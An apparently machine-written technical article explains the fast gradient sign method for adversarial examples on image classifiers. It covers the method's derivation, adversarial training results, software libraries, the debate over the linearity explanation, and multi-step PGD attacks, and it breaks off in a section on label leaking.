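# The fast gradient sign method and the linearity explanation of adversarial examples

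## How the fast gradient sign method works

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a technique for making a neural network misclassify an input. It changes every number in the input by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the network's error. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, all then at Google, introduced it in December 2014 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The method takes only a few lines of algebra and came out of their claim, still disputed, that small changes can fool neural networks because the networks behave too much like linear functions.

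### Adversarial examples and budgets

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns a probability for each class. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. FGSM measures the size of the change with the max norm, which is the largest change to any single value. An attacker with a perturbation budget of ε (epsilon) can alter every pixel at once, as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. Digital images usually store a pixel as one of 256 brightness levels, numbered 0 to 255. Researchers tend to rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight levels.

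Goodfellow and colleagues had a reason for picking this measure. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no business responding to changes smaller than that, however many pixels they touch. (Most budgets in use are bigger than one level, so the argument doesn't strictly cover them. They rest on the looser idea that a person would still read the image the same way.)

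FGSM fixes the maximum size of the perturbation and aims to raise the model's loss as much as possible within that limit. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to classify attacks. Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the target model's own gradients. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on another model and applies it to the target, which works surprisingly often.

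Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already shown in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely visible perturbations could make every network they studied misclassify images, and that many of the perturbed images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Their attack used an iterative optimiser, L-BFGS, to find a small perturbation for each image, and reran it to find how heavily to penalise the perturbation's size. This made the attack too slow for training that needs new examples at every step.

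### Deriving the step

Training a network means adjusting its weights θ to reduce a loss J(θ, x, y), which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label y of input x. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for this, computes how the loss changes with each weight. It can be continued back to the input to compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient has one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

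For a small perturbation δ, a first-order expansion of the loss gives

$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker wants to make that sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Because the max norm limits each pixel separately, the attacker can solve the problem one pixel at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ can never exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. So the best perturbation is

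$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

and the predicted gain in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …). The sizes of the entries affect how much the attacker gains but have no effect on the perturbation itself. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves exactly as far as a pixel with a huge one, since moving it costs nothing under this budget. (A pixel whose gradient is exactly zero stays where it is.)

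For an input with three values, a gradient of (0.5, −0.02, 0.1) and a budget of ε = 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and its predicted gain is 0.05 + 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.062. An alternative is to move along the raw gradient, scaled down until its largest entry is 0.1. This step is (0.1, −0.004, 0.02), and its predicted gain is about 0.052, roughly a sixth less, because it changes the first value by the full ε but the other two by much less. The gap is larger when a gradient has a few large entries and many small ones. Researchers have also tried this version, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists as "Fast grad".

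The sign is optimal only for the max norm. If the budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the raw gradient would be the best direction. In the example, the sign step has a Euclidean length of about 0.173. A raw-gradient step of that length would gain about 0.088, but it would move the first value by 0.17.

To push the network towards a particular wrong answer, an attacker computes the loss for that label and steps in the direction that should reduce it rather than increase it. Either way, the attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as one ordinary training step on the same image.

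The step is optimal for the linear approximation at x, but the derivation doesn't account for curvature, so it doesn't guarantee that the approximation still holds at a distance of ε. If the gradient changes direction within the perturbation budget, the step can land on a point the model classifies correctly even though a nearby point would be misclassified.

### Logistic regression, where the method is exact

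Logistic regression is a simple model with no such gap. It separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by computing a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x + b, and turning it into a probability. Its loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is a smooth function that always rises with z.

The loss curves, but that does no harm here. It depends on the image only through the weighted sum, and it always goes up when the margin y(w·x + b) goes down. So the attacker's real task is to lower the margin as far as possible, and the margin is exactly linear in the pixels. Its gradient is the same at every point. The FGSM step lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and no permitted perturbation can lower it further. The loss on the worst-case input is therefore

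$$\zeta\left(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\right)$$

(The paper prints a slightly different formula, with y multiplying the ε‖w‖₁ term as well, which is correct only for y = 1.)

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model got 1.6% of clean images wrong. FGSM raised the error to 99% with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1. The perturbation is the pattern of signs of the model's weights, and the researchers note that a person looking at this pattern wouldn't readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

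### What the attack did to other models in 2014

The paper then applied the same formula to models for which it is only an approximation. A softmax classifier extends logistic regression to more than two classes. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. A convolutional maxout network also applies the same small filters across the whole image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

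| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The deep networks had a slightly lower error rate than the softmax classifier, but their confidence in wrong answers was much higher, close to 100%.

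The ε values in this table are not comparable. The MNIST value is large, at a quarter of the brightness range, or about 64 levels out of 255, which anyone can see. The paper defends this by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially binary, ink or no ink, so a classifier ought to tolerate shifts of this size, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. That seems fair for MNIST, but it wouldn't apply to photographs. The CIFAR-10 value refers to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so ε = 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation and doesn't translate directly into brightness levels.

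Large size alone doesn't explain the damage, at any rate. Szegedy and colleagues had added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, which moves a pixel by about 0.24 on average, close to FGSM's 0.25, to MNIST images, and two small sigmoid networks misclassified only 5.0% and 4.3% of them. (These were different networks from Goodfellow's, so the comparison is a rough one.)

The paper's best-known example uses a much smaller budget, ε = 0.007. After an FGSM step of this size, GoogLeNet, a large image classifier from Google, labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, though the original and altered photographs look identical. An ε of 0.007 corresponds to one brightness level, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixels to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be nearly two levels. The example shows only one image, and the paper gives no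 accompanying error rate for GoogLeNet.

### Training on the attack

A fast attack makes it practical to train a model on adversarial examples made against its current weights, which is called adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a similar approach with L-BFGS examples. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it, and got a small MNIST network below 1.2% test error, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and around 1.3% with dropout (a method that switches off random units during training). The training only helped when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers.

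Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the pool with a single formula:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\left(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\right)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* sets α = 0.5, which weights the clean and attacked losses equally, and tries no other values because the initial guess worked well enough. At each step, the network computes the input gradient with its current weights, builds the attacked image and trains on both versions. The derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined, so the weight update treats the perturbation as fixed. The network learns to resist the current attack, but the update doesn't account for how the attack will change as the weights change. The paper also tests small rotations and scaled gradients, which are differentiable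 perturbations that let training account for this change. It found them much weaker as regularisers, possibly because they are easier to resist.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that adversarial training cut the error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84% on clean MNIST test images, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 images. A larger version had 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, and its training was stopped based on the error on attacked validation images, because the error on clean ones had levelled off. Five runs with different random seeds gave 0.77% four times and 0.83% once, a mean of 0.782%. The fairer baseline is the same large network without adversarial training, which overfitted slightly and scored 1.14%. The 0.782% was the best reported result for models that ignore how the pixels are arranged, but it was statistically indistinguishable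 from the previous best of 0.79%.

Adversarial training had a far larger effect on attacked images than on clean ones, cutting error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network did misclassify an attacked image, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Oddly, FGSM examples computed on the original, undefended network fooled the trained one slightly more often (19.6% of the time) than examples computed on the trained network itself. These figures are all for single-step attacks, and later multi-step attacks fooled networks trained this way far more often.

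Was the adversarial part necessary, or would any penalty on sensitivity have done the job? The natural rival is L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. For logistic regression the two look alike, since the worst-case loss above also contains ε‖w‖₁. But there the term sits inside ζ. Once the model classifies an example with room to spare, the term stops mattering: with a margin of 10 and ε‖w‖₁ equal to 2, the loss is log(1 + e⁻⁸), about 0.0003, and there is almost nothing left to gain by shrinking the weights. Weight decay goes on shrinking them regardless. (On a model too small to fit its data the margins never get that comfortable, and adversarial training just makes the underfitting worse.)

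With more than two classes, weight decay also overestimates what an attacker can do, because it in effect allows a separate perturbation for each class. A real attacker has to find one perturbation that works against all the classes at once. The paper argues that the overestimate grows in deep networks. In the experiments, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundredth of that size, left the maxout network stuck above 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not improve its performance on test images.

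The other control was training with random noise of the same size, which gave almost no protection against FGSM. Networks trained with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and those trained with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for networks with no defence. The first-order expansion explains why. The terms gᵢδᵢ of a random perturbation mostly cancel, and half the time their sum is negative, which makes the example easier to classify. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image had gradients of equal size, random ±ε noise would typically change the loss by only 1/√784, or 1/28, as much as FGSM does with the same ε.

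It was unclear where best to apply the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues got their best results by perturbing hidden layers, in a network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks with unbounded units made their hidden activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered, and they concluded that perturbing the input was usually better.

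### Software

Many Python libraries include FGSM, but of four well-known ones, most are nearly dormant. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, neither CleverHans, which Goodfellow once co-maintained, nor Foolbox has had a commit in the past year. In May 2026, the latest torchattacks release on PyPI, the Python package repository, was still version 3.5.1, from 2023. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the best maintained of the four. Its latest version, 1.20.1, dates from July 2025, according to the download tracker pepy.tech. However, according to Debian's entry for *CVE-2026-31229*, ART versions up to 1.20.1 have a security hole that lets one component execute malicious code hidden in a model file it loads for testing.

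FGSM is simple enough that the choice of library matters less than the settings. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) report a single row of results for FGSM from five libraries. But for APGD, a more elaborate attack, *Evaluating the Evaluators* found that a score measuring closeness to the best known attack fell from 90.9% with one library to 26% with another, ART.

Pixel scale is the easiest setting to get wrong. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, an ε of 8/255 changes each pixel by only about a thirtieth of one level, and almost any model will look robust. The torchattacks instructions include a warning to scale images to between 0 and 1, and Foolbox has the user state the bounds. Omitting clipping makes the attack look stronger than it is, because FGSM can push black pixels below zero and produce images that can't exist. The CleverHans function, as reproduced in IRT SystemX's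 *advertrain* documentation, clips only if the user supplies limits.

Implementations also differ in which label they use. Torchattacks takes labels from the user, normally the true ones, while older CleverHans code uses the model's own prediction if the user supplies none. If the model already misclassifies an image, a step away from the predicted label may well correct the mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) still recommends the predicted label for testing, because a perturbation built from the true label can reveal that label to a network trained on such perturbations.

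## Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues offered linearity as the explanation for adversarial examples, where earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity. Their paper makes four separate claims:

- Linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples.
- It is the main cause of adversarial examples in real networks.
- It explains why an example built for one model often fools another.
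- More nonlinear models would resist.

The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

### Many small changes that add up

In a linear model, which computes a weighted sum w·x, the FGSM step shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the input has n values and the weights have an average absolute size of m, the shift is εmn. For a fixed m, the shift grows in proportion to n, even though no input value changes by more than ε.

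An MNIST digit has n = 784 pixels. Suppose the weights have an average magnitude of m = 0.05 and each pixel changes by ε = 0.1 in the direction that lowers the output. Each pixel then lowers the output by 0.005 on average, and together they lower it by 3.92. In logistic regression, that would cut a 95% probability to about 27%. With weights of equal size, random noise of ±0.1 typically shifts the output by 1/28 as much, or 0.14, enough to cut 95% only to about 94%.

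Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the unperturbed sum w·x also grows with n. They argued that if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the sum grows as fast as the shift, so the ratio between the two stays constant. They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, about 51 times as many dimensions. A linear support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, misclassified 2.7% of clean digits at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

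Whether w·x grows as fast as the attack's shift depends on the data. Suppose the pixels have values of ±0.5 and their signs are unrelated to those of the weights. Then the terms of w·x mostly cancel, and its size typically grows from about 0.7 for 784 pixels to 5 for 40,000, while the attack's shift grows from 3.92 to 200. But when a digit is enlarged, each new pixel has nearly the same value and weight as its neighbours, so w·x and the attack's shift grow by the same factor. The experiment shows that more pixels don't always make a model easier to fool, but it doesn't cover the case where the extra pixels add new information.

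Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. The images are 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A support vector machine learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving a black-class image along the model's gradient turns the right half grey and then white, at which point a person would agree that the image has changed class. The model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension can't be sufficient by themselves to produce adversarial examples.

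The missing ingredient is a mismatch between the model's weights and the true rule. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, worked this out exactly for problems where the true rule is also linear. They count only attacks that leave the true rule's score unchanged, which means the perturbation has to be at right angles to the true weights. Whether one exists depends on how much of the model's weight vector is left over after subtracting the best-fitting multiple of the true weights. If ε times the size of that remainder is at least |w·x|, there is an attack. For Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates and a model whose errors are random, the probability of an attack at fixed ε tends to one as the dimension grows, unless the model's weights align perfectly with the true ones. (Sparse weights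 can behave differently.)

The black-and-white problem is close to the case of perfect alignment. Models trained on limited, noisy data will rarely align perfectly, so the claim that linearity is sufficient to cause adversarial examples mostly holds for data with many roughly independent dimensions.

### Evidence from trained networks

Linearity can be the main cause of adversarial examples only if deep networks, which are nonlinear overall, behave roughly linearly over the distance an attack covers. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this because designers favor nearly linear networks, which are easier to train. For example, many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged.

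"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also gives some direct evidence. It plots a maxout network's score for each digit on one image of a 4 as ε varies along the FGSM direction. The scores look piecewise linear, and the wrong answers persist over a wide range of ε. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might sit in tiny pockets scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals. The plot doesn't fit that suggestion, although it covers only one image and one network.

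Two other experiments tested rival explanations. The first tested whether adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging several networks should remove them. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples aimed at the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those aimed at just one member. The second tested whether a model that also learns what digits look like is harder to fool. One such generative model, the MP-DBM, misclassified 97.5% of adversarial examples.

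A nearly linear function also keeps growing far from the data, so a nearly linear network should make confident predictions on meaningless inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit 98.35% of the time, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those predictions.

Tanay and Griffin doubted that linear models and deep networks suffer from the same problem. The perturbation that fools a linear classifier on MNIST is plainly visible, and they thought it looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the one that fools GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like noise.

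They proposed "boundary tilting" instead. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A class boundary can tilt along the directions where the data barely vary, with almost no loss of accuracy, until it passes very close to every image. In their experiments, support vector machines with weak regularisation had strongly tilted boundaries and were easy to fool, and heavy regularisation mostly prevented this. But a tilted boundary can be flat, so the proposal is compatible with linearity. It gives a reason for the bad weights that are assumed without explanation in the 2014 argument.

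In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and their algorithm finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region to the next. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions. On one of their two image datasets, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many regions as a random line of the same length. Gradients along the FGSM lines differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. They concluded that these results falsified the linearity explanation's basic assumption.

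That claim is too strong. The explanation doesn't need an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same region, as Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge. Comparing whole gradients is also a stricter test than necessary, because the attack depends only on the slope of the loss along its own path. If the gradient at the start of the sign step is (0.5, −0.02, 0.1), the loss rises by 0.62 per unit of ε. If the gradient further along the step were (0.1, −0.5, 0.02), it would point in a very different direction, but the loss would still rise at the same rate.

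Their measurement is stronger evidence against the idea that FGSM finds the *worst* perturbation. If the gradient changes this much, a more damaging perturbation could easily exist. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) makes a similar objection, that excessive linearity does not easily explain why attacks with many small steps beat a single large one.

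### Theorems about random networks

Mathematicians have proved a version of the linearity explanation for networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

$$f(x) = \frac{\pm\psi(w_1 \cdot x) \pm \dots \pm \psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Here k is the number of hidden units, ψ is the activation function, each w is a random vector of length about 1, and each plus or minus sign is random. The input has d values and a Euclidean length of √d.

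With high probability, the output and the length of the gradient are both of order 1. For smooth activations, the curvature is only about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, and the function is close to linear on that scale. A gradient step of roughly constant length therefore changes the output's sign. This step is about 1/√d of the input's length, which is 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), before multiplying by the theorem's constants.

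(The proof uses the raw gradient, because it measures perturbations by Euclidean length. ReLU networks need a separate argument, since their gradient jumps, and both versions require the number of hidden units to be less than exponential in d.)

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width and proved a similar result for deeper networks. Their proof requires the function to be approximately linear only along the gradient, which is much easier to reconcile with Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements.

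Adversarial examples can exist for reasons other than linearity. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that they exist for random convolutional networks, using the geometric fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set of reasonable size. The proof doesn't show how to find the perturbation, whereas linearity explains why a single gradient step, which takes little compute, is so often enough to find one.

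These theorems apply to networks with random weights, as they are before training. Such a network has learned nothing and its output has no correct value, so an "adversarial example" here is just a small change to the input that flips the output's sign. Training could make the network more or less fragile. Montanari and Wu mention a theorem by Vardi and colleagues on trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it applies when the number of training examples is at most about √d, which is about 55 images for CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000. Bubeck and colleagues also point out that adversarial training can produce networks that withstand one gradient step but not several, and theory has yet to explain these networks properly.

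### Slope is not the same as linearity

The claim that more nonlinear models would resist adversarial examples rested mainly on radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose units respond strongly only near a stored point. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST with ε = 0.25. It got 55.4% of the examples wrong, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. They called such networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled, but this does not help when an application needs the right answer.

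RBF networks also generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with quadratic units, but every model nonlinear enough to resist adversarial examples had high training error.

Sotoudeh and Thakur found what looks like the opposite, that robust networks were *more* linear than ordinary ones. They examined networks trained on multi-step attacks and others trained with DiffAI, a method that computes bounds on a network's output over a whole neighbourhood of each input. For the same change in input, these networks crossed up to five times fewer linear regions than ordinary ones.

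The conflict comes from treating linearity and sensitivity as the same thing. The function w·x is exactly linear whether its weights have size 0.05 or 0.0005, but in the example above the attack shifts the output by 3.92 in the first case and by 0.0392 in the second. To resist the attack, a model needs a slope that is small compared with its margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes. Dividing all the weights by 100 reduces the slope, but it also divides the clean output by 100, so (leaving aside any constant term) every attack that worked before still works.

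A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it can't be flat near its training examples and still give them different outputs. A deep network can be nearly flat around each example and steep in between. It is then very linear close to the data and nonlinear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues were right that some nonlinearity is necessary, but it has to be in the right places, and making a network less linear near the data wouldn't in general help. (Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer regions makes a network robust or is just a by-product of robustness.)

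### Why adversarial examples transfer

An FGSM perturbation can fool another model if it is large enough and points in broadly the same direction as that model's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks trained for the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, which would explain why they share weaknesses and even make the same mistakes.

To test this, they took adversarial examples that fooled a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this gap comes from the shallow models' different error rates. When the softmax classifier was also wrong, it agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network when it was wrong.

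The difference is in the predicted direction, but 54.3% is far more than the 11% expected from a random choice among the nine wrong digits. The RBF network also chose the softmax classifier's class 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that the RBF network has a strong linear component. Both figures could equally mean that some digits are easy to confuse, whatever the model. The researchers claimed only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, which seems about right for one experiment on MNIST.

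The main rival explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that standard datasets contain many "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and meaningless to people. In one experiment, they perturbed images towards a different class, relabelled them as that class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels look wrong to a person, but the new network still learned to classify ordinary images, so the perturbations must have contained information about the classes. On this view, adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn the same brittle patterns from the same data.

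This doesn't contradict linearity, as Montanari and Wu note. A pixel that is weakly correlated with the label is a simple non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues explain why training would give it some weight and, by the dimension argument, an attacker can add up thousands of such weights. The agreement between softmax and maxout fits both accounts equally well.

Later papers have qualified the feature account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that brittle patterns are often entangled with the robust ones people recognise, and uses this entanglement to build highly effective transfer attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the brittle patterns are, arguing that a truly useful feature should also let a network learn good general representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial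 bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without using predictive features. Such examples would presumably transfer badly.

### Superposition

Another recent explanation attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Many networks do this, and the directions that stand for different features then have to overlap. When the network reads off one feature, it also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so this interference stays small. An attacker can increase it by activating many features in combinations that natural images never produce. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that the image classifier ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers,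 so some overlap is unavoidable.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and ResNet-18 and concludes that superposition is "at least one causal factor". Superposition would help explain why perturbations look like noise, since the attack changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Much as in the dimension argument, an attacker lines up many small contributions that would normally stay small or cancel.

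### The role of dimension, revisited in 2026

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran a much larger version of the test that Tanay and Griffin tried with enlarged digits. They made their images by shrinking both high-resolution photographs and generated images, so the larger versions contained more information, unlike the enlarged digits. They trained 192 networks on images from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels and measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

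Going from 64×64 to 400×400 images multiplies the number of pixels by 39. For the most robust network at each size, the change needed per pixel fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on a task of identifying which AI generator made an image. Both results are between two predictions. The change per pixel should fall by a factor of 39 if the total perturbation needed stays constant, as in the random-network theorems, and shouldn't fall at all if Tanay and Griffin's scaling holds.

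Dimension can't fully explain this, however. For an undefended ResNet-50 on the generator task, the change needed fell by a factor of more than 130. Shrinking an image destroys fine detail, so networks trained at different image sizes probably rely on different cues. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger when the cues are weak, but they leave the underlying cause open.

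The new measurements also cast doubt on a family of theorems showing that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable for any classifier. Those proofs assume that each class is spread fairly evenly through the space of possible images. The measured volume of a class shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, so the theorems don't guarantee adversarial examples for these images.

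Salvatore and colleagues look at a different dimension, that of the region a network assigns to a class. They repeatedly started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network classified the image as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. The estimate for a standard CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real images of one class, depending on the method. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog must be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, although the most robust still had about 250 dimensions.

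This fits the 2014 finding that networks confidently classify pure noise as digits. But the correlation is weaker evidence about causes than it looks. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny step, so its samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. The estimated dimension is therefore partly another measure of how easily gradient steps change the network's prediction. Salvatore and colleagues checked that the distance to these regions from real images closely tracks the distance from noise, so the result isn't confined to nonsense inputs. But that check, too, measures how far a gradient attack has to move the input.

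## Why robustness to one-step attacks can be false

Because real loss functions are curved, a network that withstands FGSM may still fail on other changes of the same size. From 2016 on, researchers using attacks with several small steps found that many networks trained on one-step attacks were about as easy to fool as before.

### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended FGSM in the obvious way. Their Basic Iterative Method works as follows:

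1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, starting with the original.
2. Move every pixel by a small amount α along the sign of its gradient.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 255, move it back to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat from the new image.

The iterative attack uses a step size α of one brightness level. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That is enough for a pixel to change by the full ε. The attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a nonlinear loss.

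Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, repeats the same update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here Π is the projection back into the budget, which for the max norm is the clipping in step 3. PGD differs in starting from a random point within the budget, so its first step doesn't depend on the gradient at the original image, which may be misleading. An attacker can also run PGD many times from different starts and keep the most damaging result.

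To study the loss, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though a few isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. Some of the perturbations they found pointed against the gradient at the original image, so under the linear approximation, these perturbations should have made the image easier to classify.

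The same paper wrote the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation of each image that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those perturbed images. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted attack on it can succeed. But training uses only the perturbations its attack finds, so a low training loss guarantees robustness only if the attack gets close to that maximum. FGSM training solves the inner maximisation for a linear approximation of the loss.

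Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. FGSM therefore overstated robustness by about ten points, even though the network was partly robust to PGD. Networks trained on FGSM examples with large ε had no robustness to PGD and also did poorly on clean images. With smaller ε, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, which made FGSM a reasonable attack to train on.

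### The ImageNet experiment

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* tested one-step training on Inception v3, a large image classifier. The training data was ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers replaced half of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions, made by one sign step towards the class the network considered least likely. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 levels, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only to that value.

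| Attack | ε (of 255) | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards least likely class | 8 | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Iterated, towards least likely class | 8 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Iterated, towards least likely class | 16 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterated, away from true class | 16 | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The trained network did almost as well against the one-step attack as on clean images. But it did barely better than an undefended network against the iterated version of the same attack, and slightly worse than one against the other iterated attack. The researchers also tried training on iterated examples, but this took a lot of computation and didn't help. They suspected that their networks were too small. Mądry and colleagues, who got PGD training to work on smaller images, also found that it needed much larger networks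 than ordinary training.

### Label leaking

In the same experiments, a network trained and tested with FGSM was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 86.2%, 87.6%, 88.7% and 87.0% of images attacked with ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16.

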